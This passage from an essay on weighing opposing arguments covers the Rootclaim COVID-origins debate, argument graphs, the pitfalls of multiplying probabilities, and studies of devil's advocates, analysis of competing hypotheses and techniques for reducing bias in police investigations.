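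Wilf and Miller chose the two judges together and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Will van Treuren had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician with experience in virology. They gave separate verdicts, and both ruled for Miller. Stansifer calculated odds of about 1,300 to 1 in favor of an animal origin, and van Treuren calculated about 285 to 1. Neither trusted these numbers much. Van Treuren thought such calculations make reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective.

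The origin of the virus is still unproven, so we can't tell from the verdict whether following the replies led the judges to the truth. But the debate left an unusually full record of people trying to reach the truth this way.

### The early cases around the market

Miller relied most on where the first known patients were. Worobey, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*, mapped the homes of 155 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. The median distance from these homes to the market was 4.3 km, compared with 16.1 km for the city's population. The 120 patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it (median 4.0 km) than the 35 with a known link (median 5.7 km).

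The main objection, made in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, is that the authorities assumed the market was the source and searched mostly for patients who lived near it or had a link to it. If so, the cases would cluster there even if the outbreak had started elsewhere. Wilf made a similar objection in the debate.

Miller replied that officials only began looking for market links on 30 December, so the earliest cases were free of that bias. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander adds that a market link did not become part of the diagnostic criteria until 3 January. He quotes Worobey's finding that 10 of the 19 earliest cases in one group of Wuhan hospitals had such a link. Worobey and colleagues also tested how robust their result was to bias by removing the unlinked patients who lived nearest the market. They could remove 36 before the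 rest were no longer significantly centred on it.

The physicist Michael Weissman then used the map to argue against its makers. If the outbreak began at the market, he reasoned, patients with no link to it must have caught the virus through a longer chain of infections, so they should have lived further away than patients with a link. They lived closer, as one would expect if doctors had searched the neighbourhood for cases. Alexander answered that vendors could have infected people in nearby restaurants, while customers came from all over the city to buy unusual meat. This is possible, but he offered this explanation after seeing the map and gave no data on where the vendors or customers went.

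Débarre and Worobey (2024), in *Confirmation of the centrality of the Huanan market among early COVID-19 cases*, argue that the large number of patients with no link to the market disproves the claim that officials found cases through such links. This answers the concern about a bias towards people with a link, but not about a bias towards people who lived nearby. *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter* answers part of the concern about nearby residents by pointing out that living near the market was never a criterion for counting a case, though doctors in the area could still have been more alert to possible cases.

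Stoyan and Chiu (2022) argued that statistics did not prove the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market was the epicentre. They disputed the method used to find the centre of the cases, and their own test excluded the market as the centre. Débarre and Worobey replied that the source of an outbreak need not be at its exact centre. They also found that, with a better method of smoothing the map, the densest point fell at the entrance to the market's car park. Stoyan and Chiu say that neither their analysis nor Worobey's can support or reject either theory of the origin. They are right that a map of patients' homes can't show how the virus reached the market, but it can still make one theory more likely than the other.

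Later work weakened part of the case for a market origin. A companion to Worobey's paper had argued that the virus probably jumped to humans twice, which a lab leak would not easily explain. Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science* reports that correcting an error in that companion paper makes one jump more likely than two. A single jump is compatible with either theory.

Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, also compares Wuhan with a 2020 outbreak at a Beijing market. All 377 known patients in the Beijing outbreak had a link to the market, but only 35 of 155 in Wuhan had a link to the market there. To Weissman, this suggests that the virus was already spreading elsewhere in Wuhan. But Beijing officials were tracing a known disease, whereas doctors in Wuhan did not yet know it existed, so many of the Wuhan patients could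 have had links that nobody discovered.

### Argument graphs and the last word

In *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave disputes like this a formal shape. An argument graph shows each argument as a point, with an arrow from each argument to any that it attacks. The simplest way to decide which arguments to accept has three steps:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
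2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Ignore the attacks made by rejected arguments, and repeat until nothing changes.

Some arguments may remain undecided, such as two that attack only each other.

One thread of the debate concerned a patient called Mr Chen, who had no known link to the market. The first confirmed market case, a vendor, fell ill around 11 December. The table sets out this thread as a chain, in which each argument is a rebuttal of the one above it. The strengths are invented, and the last two columns show the position after each new argument.

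| Argument | Strength of the attack | Verdict on A | Chance that A survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The outbreak began at the market. | – | Accepted | 100% |
| B: Mr Chen fell ill on 8 December, before anyone at the market. | 0.5 | Rejected | 50% |
| C: He was in hospital for dental trouble that day and caught COVID on 16 December. | 0.8 | Accepted | 90% |
| D: The only source for that is an anonymous interview. | 0.3 | Rejected | 78% |
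| E: Two hospital doctors gave the later date, and other records agree. | 0.7 | Accepted | 86% |

When the chain ends at D, nothing attacks D, so it is accepted and C is rejected. B then has no accepted attacker, so it is accepted and A is rejected. Adding E reverses all of these decisions and restores A, because under Dung's rules the verdict on a chain like this depends only on which side made the last argument.

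This makes the rules easy to exploit, even by accident. Someone who can stop at any time can do so just after their own side has answered, and feel that they have followed the argument to its end. Weissman's 2026 paper again cites an official report that dates the first known case to 8 December, so a reader who stopped there would reject A. Readers therefore need a stopping rule that doesn't depend on which side is ahead, such as a fixed number of replies for each side. The debate had such a rule because it was planned as three sessions.

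Dung's basic rules also let any unanswered attack defeat an argument, however weak the attack is. Another of Wilf's objections was that whoever infected Mr Chen must have been ill before him and had no known link to the market either. If nobody answered this, the rules would reject A. But the objection is weak because most infections went undetected, so the virus could have passed from the market to Mr Chen through people nobody identified.

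The last column of the table allows for weak attacks. Let w be the chance that an attack would succeed if nobody answered it. If these chances are independent, the chance that A survives the whole chain is

1 − w₁ + w₁w₂ − w₁w₂w₃ + w₁w₂w₃w₄ − …

This is the chance that A survives this one dispute, not the chance that A is true. Each new reply can change the result by no more than the product of the strengths before it. After E, that product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.084, so even a perfect answer to E would lower A's chance by only about 8 points. A second stopping rule is therefore to stop when the next reply could no longer change one's decision. If every attack had a strength of 0.9, a fifth reply could still change the result by up to 66 points, and it would be worth reading on.

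People seem to treat refuted objections in a similar way. Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, gave people short arguments and asked how confident they were in the conclusions. In one example, a car will stop because its battery is dead. The objection is that the owner had the battery replaced that day, and the reply is that the garage was closed. Confidence in the first conclusion fell after the objection and rose after the reply, but not to its original level.

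Dung's rules fully restore an argument once its attacker is defeated, so they don't describe what these people did. That doesn't make the people irrational, because the argument that defeats the attacker might itself be wrong. This is why A recovers only to 90% after C in the table. An objection that is certainly false should leave no doubt, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would dismiss such an objection completely.

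### How one number decided the odds

Alexander collected the calculations of both judges, both debaters and two observers (himself and Daniel Filan). Each had multiplied the prior odds by a series of likelihood ratios. By far the most important ratio was how many times more likely the first known cases were to appear at the market if the virus came from an animal than if it leaked from a lab. The last column below replaces each person's figure for this ratio with Wilf's.

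| Person | Final odds | Ratio for the first cases at the market | Odds with Wilf's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 for an animal | 2,000 | 1.3 to 1 for an animal |
| Van Treuren | 285 to 1 for an animal | 1,000 | 1.8 to 1 for a leak |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for an animal | 333 | 6.6 to 1 for a leak |
| Alexander | 17 to 1 for an animal | 500 | 15 to 1 for a leak |
| Wilf | 530 to 1 for a leak | 2 | 530 to 1 for a leak |

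A reader testing a belief about the origin would therefore learn more from this ratio than from 20 smaller disputes. Miller pointed out that only about 1 in 10,000 Wuhan residents worked at the market, so the first known case of a leaked virus was very unlikely to be a vendor there. Wilf replied to Alexander in *COVID origins debate* (2024), where he called the market evidence negligible and raised two main objections.

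The first was that Miller's figure is only half of a likelihood ratio. An animal virus could also have reached people at a restaurant, a farm or another market. Wilf put the chance of its first appearing at Huanan below 3%, while Alexander put it at 25%. Alexander therefore divided 10,000 by 4, then by 5 in case his reasoning was wrong, to get his ratio of 500.

Wilf also objected that outbreaks are more likely to appear at a seafood market than at a random place. When China had almost no COVID, new outbreaks kept appearing at such markets, including the one in Beijing. Miller answered that infected frozen goods had brought the virus there. Wilf replied that many other places receive frozen goods, and Alexander answered that some of them, such as docks and warehouses, had outbreaks too. Wilf thought a leak had at least a 1% chance of first showing up at Huanan. He put the chance at 3% for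 an animal origin, so the ratio is at most 3.

### Why long multiplications mislead

During the debate, Miller showed a slide that multiplied about 20 improbabilities to reach odds of 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak. He later explained that he was mocking a figure of 700 million to 1 that Wilf had mentioned for the other side. The slide is still a good example of how multiplying many likelihood ratios produces overconfidence.

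Two probabilities can be multiplied directly only if they are independent. In general,

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

One dispute concerned the furin cleavage site, a part of the virus that helps it enter cells in the airways. Suppose an engineer would choose one of its odd features 1 time in 10 and another 1 time in 20. If the two choices were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 200. But a scientist deliberately testing unusual designs might well choose both. If the second feature had a 1 in 2 chance given the first, the chance of both would be 1 in 20, and the evidence against engineering would be ten times weaker.

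The error from counting the same fact more than once grows with each repetition. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If they are really two facts, each described in five ways, the correct figure is 3², or 9 to 1.

A single extreme number can also mislead because the argument behind it may be wrong. Wilf gave the example of a DNA match that would occur by chance once in a billion times. An innocent suspect is far more likely than that to match, because the laboratory might have mixed up its samples. If an argument has a chance e of being wrong, the probability to use is

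(1 − e) × p + e × q

where p is the argument's own figure and q is the probability if the argument is wrong. With p at 1 in 10,000, e at 5% and q at 10%, the result is about 1 in 200. Doubts about the argument have made the evidence 50 times weaker.

Wilf had discounted his own evidence in this way. He thought he could have argued that the furin site had a one-in-a-million chance of arising naturally, but he used 1 in 20. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he complained that he had lost the debate because of this steelmanning, since the judges in effect averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones. He is right that a discount has to apply to both sides. But the judges said they had not relied mainly on the calculations, and Alexander still favoured an animal origin after discounting the market evidence.

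Wilf also thought that Miller's skill had distracted the judges from the larger picture. He conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone. For future debates, he wants more feedback from the judges during the debate and written arguments, which depend less on memory and quick thinking. He offered a rematch, which Miller declined. After 15 hours of debate, the two sides were no closer to agreement, and Rootclaim had raised its estimate of the probability of a leak.

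### When each side sounds convincing in turn

Alexander had described a more basic difficulty years earlier, in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose revised ancient history relied on planetary catastrophes, and found him persuasive. Then he read the critics and thought they were obviously right, until he read the replies to them. Alexander concluded that, in a field he did not know, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. If good advocates persuade a layman 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 1. Reading more replies would then change which side the layman believed without making that belief more likely to be correct.

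Yet the debate persuaded Alexander. He began near 50% for an animal origin and ended at 90%, which requires a combined likelihood ratio of 9. If Miller was good enough to persuade a careful viewer 90% of the time when he was right and 60% when he was wrong, the fact that he persuaded Alexander would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which justifies a move to 60%. A move to 90% would be justified only if Miller persuaded such a viewer just 10% of the time when he was wrong. Alexander's defence is that the debate had well-informed opponents and expert judges, which a reader alone with a book lacks. This should make it harder for a false argument to survive, but nobody knows how much harder.

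One way out is to check a few decisive facts oneself. For example, Alexander says that researchers tested blood from 30,000 people who donated in autumn 2019 and found no COVID antibodies. He argues that if even a few hundred of Wuhan's 12 million residents had been infected, at least one should have turned up. If k residents were infected, the chance that none of the donors was among them is about

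e^(−k/400)

For 300 infections, this probability is 47%, so the test could easily have found none of them. It falls to 5% only at about 1,200 infections. The test is therefore good evidence against thousands of early cases but weak evidence against a few hundred, even if donors were typical residents and the test detected every infected donor. A layman can work this out without judging which debater sounds more expert.

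Readers can also look for points that one side never answers well. Miller had no strong answer to the coincidence that the outbreak began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. He put the chance of a natural pandemic starting there at 3%, perhaps as high as 10%. Wilf had trouble explaining why a virus already spreading in Wuhan for weeks left no other visible cluster. Neither gap settles the question, but both are better places to look for new evidence than Mr Chen's dental records.

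Comparing predictions takes less expertise, provided the two sides predict different things. Alexander bet that new evidence would not lead superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to favour a leak within two years. In *Open Thread 446* (2026), he reports that they still favoured a natural origin about as much as before, and that he won $250,000. He admits that he was betting at least as much that decisive evidence rarely appears so late and that people rarely change their minds without it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the origin. An infected animal in the market's supply chain, or an unpublished close relative of the virus in the laboratory's records, would be much stronger evidence.

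The essay's own answer was to defer to experts, which here mostly favours an animal origin. Alexander cites a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists whose answers leaned that way. According to the University of Sydney's *covid conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025), the World Health Organization's advisory group called spread from animals "the best supported hypothesis" in June 2025. But the group also said the origin was not conclusively known, and *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) notes that a leak can't be ruled out.

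Official bodies also disagree. In January 2025, the US Central Intelligence Agency said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Someone who chooses between the virologists and the intelligence agency after learning their conclusions can pick whichever agrees with them. Deciding beforehand whose expertise fits the question, and what would count against trusting them, is safer. Alexander reports that early in the pandemic some virologists privately rated a leak as likely as not while discouraging the idea in public, which is one reason for caution about trusting them.

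## Devil's advocates, detectives and intelligence analysts

In Rootclaim's debate, each side faced an opponent who believed his own case and had money at stake. Organisations can rarely arrange that, so some build opposition into their procedures. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth traces the practice to 1587, when the Catholic Church began having a "devil's advocate" argue against each candidate for sainthood. In a company, a devil's advocate is usually a group member assigned to argue against the option the group prefers, whatever they privately think.

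### Appointed critics and real disagreement

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether a devil's advocate changes the evidence a group looks at. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually favoured the same option, while in others, one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate.

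Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) explain in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* that experiments like this measure bias in much the same way as selective exposure experiments, except that the group chooses together. The group makes a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in, and then picks which expert articles for and against that decision to read.

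Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, report that appointed devil's advocates made the choice of articles less one-sided, but real disagreement reduced the bias more.

Confidence seems to explain much of the difference, because a group that disagrees is less sure of its decision. Kerschreiter and colleagues studied 44 like-minded groups of trainee sergeants at a German naval college, who discussed whether Germany should have a professional army. In these groups, 73% of the articles requested supported the group's decision. The share was just as high when the groups expected to refute opposing arguments, although reading those arguments would have helped them prepare. Groups of school students discussing a different question did adapt, choosing slightly more opposing articles than supporting ones when they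 expected to refute opponents. A further experiment suggested that confidence explained this contrast, because moderately confident groups adapted to the task while highly confident ones looked for support whatever the task.

These experiments counted articles and did not measure the quality of decisions. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a hiring problem with a right answer that members could find only by pooling what each of them knew. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, while groups whose members disagreed had a better chance. There is also some evidence that people make better judgements when exposed to a devil's advocate, from a 1990 research summary by Schwenk cited in De Dreu and Weingart (2003).

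### Why playing a part may not be enough

Nemeth and her students compared sincere and role-played dissent. In their first experiment, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum, and the messages from the other three members came from a script. In some groups, one scripted member argued for a high sum, apparently because she believed in it. In others, she made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

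Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position, as if they had used the exercise to convince themselves.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether it helps to know what a devil's advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem, and participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Some groups knew that their devil's advocate disagreed with the position she argued, some knew that she agreed with it, and some didn't know her opinion. None of these devil's advocates improved the number or quality of solutions, but a sincere dissenter, whom nobody had asked to object, did.

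Part of the reason may be that sincere disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose a group is 80% sure its choice is good, and a colleague who knows the same facts objects to 60% of bad choices and 20% of good ones. Her objection is three times as likely if the choice is bad, so it should lower the group's confidence to 57% even before she gives any reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every choice, good or bad, so the objection alone should leave the group's confidence at 80%.

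That can't be the whole explanation, because the devil's advocate who openly believed her own arguments had no more effect than the others. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone they know is playing a role, because she shows no courage in speaking up and there is no point in trying to change her mind. The sincere dissenter was also following a script, so the effect depended on whether participants thought she meant it.

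Neither experiment's task had a right answer, and having more ideas doesn't guarantee a better decision. But both experiments support Mill's advice to hear opposing arguments from people who believe them.

When nobody disagrees, Nemeth recommends a more demanding exercise than ten minutes of role-play. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, she describes how staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about what they wrote. She says this is about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get, but gives no figures on whether it improves the firm's investments.

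### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried to build the challenge into the analysis itself, so that it doesn't depend on a critic. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book published by the CIA, set out a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). It has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses.
2. List the evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether they are consistent.
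4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Keep the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies, however much evidence supports the others.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones.
8. List future events that would count for or against the conclusion.

Suppose a turbine at a power station stops, and an analyst wants to know why. The evidence here is invented.

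| Evidence | Equipment fault | Operator error | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turbine stopped suddenly | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It had passed an inspection the week before | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Records show the operator followed the checklist | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistencies | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The analyst removes the first row because it doesn't help them choose between the hypotheses. Working along each row helps because it makes the analyst ask whether they would also expect the evidence if a rival hypothesis were true, which Nickerson says people often forget to ask.

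But the table picks sabotage, which is probably wrong. Suppose that 60% of such stoppages come from faults, 38% from operator error and 2% from sabotage. Suppose also that "inconsistent" evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true, and "consistent" evidence a 90% chance. Multiplying these figures for each hypothesis gives:

- Equipment fault: 0.60 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108
- Operator error: 0.38 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.068
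- Sabotage: 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.016

Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 56%, 36% and 8%. Sabotage is the least likely explanation, even though nothing contradicts it. Counting inconsistencies ignores how common each cause is (its base rate). It also favours hypotheses that can fit any evidence, as stories about secret plots often can.

### Does the technique work?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half were trained in the technique and then used it, while the rest worked however they liked. Everyone had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke. The analysts knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe and what share of the population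 each tribe made up.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered which evidence was most informative | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be checked |
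| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

ACH made the analysts more thorough in several ways but barely more accurate, partly because few of them used the population shares. By Bayes' rule, the right answer was the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46% and made up 30% of the population. The Acanda had a probability of 8% and made up 5%. Dividing each tribe's probability by its population share gives about 1.5 for the Conda and 1.6 for the Acanda, so the evidence alone fitted both about equally well, and analysts needed the population shares to tell which was more likely.

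The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since the difference of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Larger tests have also found no benefit. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested 227 people with evidence of varying reliability, and those using ACH did no better than those without it. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case and again found no benefit. The students didn't show much bias to begin with, so ACH had little to correct. The most favourable result comes from Lehner and colleagues' 2008 study of only 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with some.

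Defenders can reply that most of these analysts did not really use ACH. Only 20% of the trained analysts in the tribe experiment relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the technique requires, while 76% added up evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues agree that researchers should test the technique as Heuer designed it. But the analysts were probably right to depart from the rule, because it discards information. British Defence Intelligence also departs from it, instructing analysts in a manual to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true.

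Another defence is that ACH lets other people check an analyst's reasoning. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it for controversial questions because it leaves an "audit trail". *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a summary of a later book that Heuer co-wrote, says analysts also value such techniques for bringing disagreements into the open early. According to the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, Jack Davis, a CIA analyst for decades, described structured analysis as insurance against relying on private judgement, unstructured debate and the boss's opinion.

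These are reasonable aims, but the tribe experiment casts doubt on the audit trail. More than a third of the analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, so a colleague checking the table would not have learned how they decided.

The strongest point in ACH's favour may be that it begins with a full list of hypotheses, which could help when nobody has thought of the right explanation, as may happen in real intelligence work. The experiment could not test this because it gave analysts all four hypotheses, and nearly everyone considered them all. Dhami and colleagues doubt that ACH would do better on messy problems than on a tidy one. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but less so for thinking of hypotheses.

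### Telling detectives to prove themselves wrong

Police can pursue the wrong person when they settle on one explanation too soon. In June 2000, someone attacked two children in a park in the Dutch town of Schiedam and killed one of them. Police soon focused on a man known as Kees B, who had a history of sexual interest in children and confessed to the crime. A court convicted him even though he did not match the surviving child's description and records showed that he could not have reached the park in time. Years later, another man confessed, and DNA evidence confirmed his guilt.

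After this case, Dutch police introduced a kind of devil's advocate, an investigator from outside the team who checks whether the evidence supports the team's theory and whether the team has pursued alternatives. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this can encourage critical thinking, but that the effects are subtle and depend heavily on whether the team's leader is open to criticism. The police also adopted the Scenario Reconstruction Method, in which investigators work out several versions of what could have happened and then try to disprove each one.

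Lenz and colleagues tested these two parts of the method on 293 current and future German police officers, using the Schiedam case with Kees B's name changed. Half named the most likely culprit and listed the evidence against him. The other half used the evidence to reconstruct two possible versions of events. All the officers then learned that Kees B would have had at most seven minutes to find the children, commit the crime and escape. Half of each group listed how this supported their first answer, and the other half listed how it contradicted that answer. Everyone then proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated Kees B's guilt from 0 to 100.

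| First task | Looked for support | Looked for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Named a suspect | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Reconstructed events | 44.3 | 44.7 |

Kees B was innocent, so lower ratings were more accurate. Neither instruction lowered them, alone or combined with the other. With groups of this size, a true improvement of more than about 4 points from either instruction is unlikely. Ratings could have fallen much further, since all four groups rated his guilt above 40. Officers attached to criminal investigation departments rated it about 9 points higher than the others did.

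The instructions did affect what officers wanted to do next. Officers who had reconstructed events proposed more steps to gather evidence, rather than steps centred on a suspect, and those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps to test their assumptions. This could matter in a real investigation, where the next step determines what evidence turns up. But two people scoring the same proposals often disagreed, and both effects disappeared when Lenz and colleagues analysed only the officers who had clearly followed both instructions.

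Lenz and colleagues suggest several reasons why the guilt ratings did not improve:

- A brief instruction may be too weak to overcome the bias, whereas the full method guides investigators at every stage.
- The officers may not have been biased against Kees B in the first place. Among the 159 who clearly named a most likely suspect, more named the surviving child than Kees B.
- Nobody told the officers what their proposed steps would have uncovered, so better plans had no chance to change their minds.

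The second explanation matters because a remedy can't remove a bias that isn't there, so the experiment doesn't show that trying to disprove a theory is useless. In a 2009 study by O'Brien that Lenz and colleagues cite, telling people to disprove their first theory reduced confirmation bias, but having them think of alternatives did not.

Training with feedback may work better than a single instruction. Axt and To describe a programme that elicits confirmation bias in people, then gives them feedback on how biased they were and shows them videos of experts explaining the bias. Business students who had this training did better on a case study that often produces the bias.

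### Who should supply the opposing case?

The police officers had to find the flaws in their own theory. In the 1984 experiments, people also had to consider the opposite for themselves, which made their judgements more balanced. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) compared writing one's own counter-arguments with being given them.

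Siebert and Siebert had 366 people read about a study which found that firefighters who take risks are better at their job, then told them that the study was made up. Afterwards, 251 of them still believed its conclusion more than they had at the start. These people were randomly assigned to one of four treatments. One group wrote at least three arguments that cautious firefighters are better, after seeing an example. Another read three such arguments. A third read a short explanation of why people cling to beliefs after learning that the evidence was false, and the fourth filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table shows average opinions from 1 to 7, where 7 means that risk-takers are much better and 4 is neutral.

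| Treatment | At the start | After learning the study was false | After the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote counter-arguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read counter-arguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Read about the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Writing counter-arguments removed about 40% of the leftover belief, and reading them removed all of it. Compared with the questionnaire group, the effects were d = 0.43 for writing, 1.36 for reading and 0.44 for the explanation of the bias. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people could not think of good arguments, or did not make the effort. Gamba's students, most of whom had money at stake, changed their opinions much more when they wrote for the other side. Coming up with counter-arguments may therefore work well for people who are motivated enough to find them.

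The result doesn't prove that supplied arguments make people more accurate. The experimenters shifted opinions one way with a false study, then back with one-sided arguments. It was partly luck that the arguments almost exactly cancelled the study's effect, and the average ended slightly below where it began. The same three arguments might have misled someone who had never read the false study. Most participants also had no reason to care about firefighters' attitudes to risk, and people might resist persuasion more on a subject that mattered to them.

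Still, these experiments give an organisation good reason to get the opposing case from someone who didn't make the decision, and preferably from someone who believes that case. It could ask members for their views separately before they meet, so that disagreement comes out before the group becomes confident. If everyone agrees, it can look outside. For example, after the Catholic Church abolished the post of devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. The Church heard the case from someone who believed it, though it decided that his argument was irrelevant.
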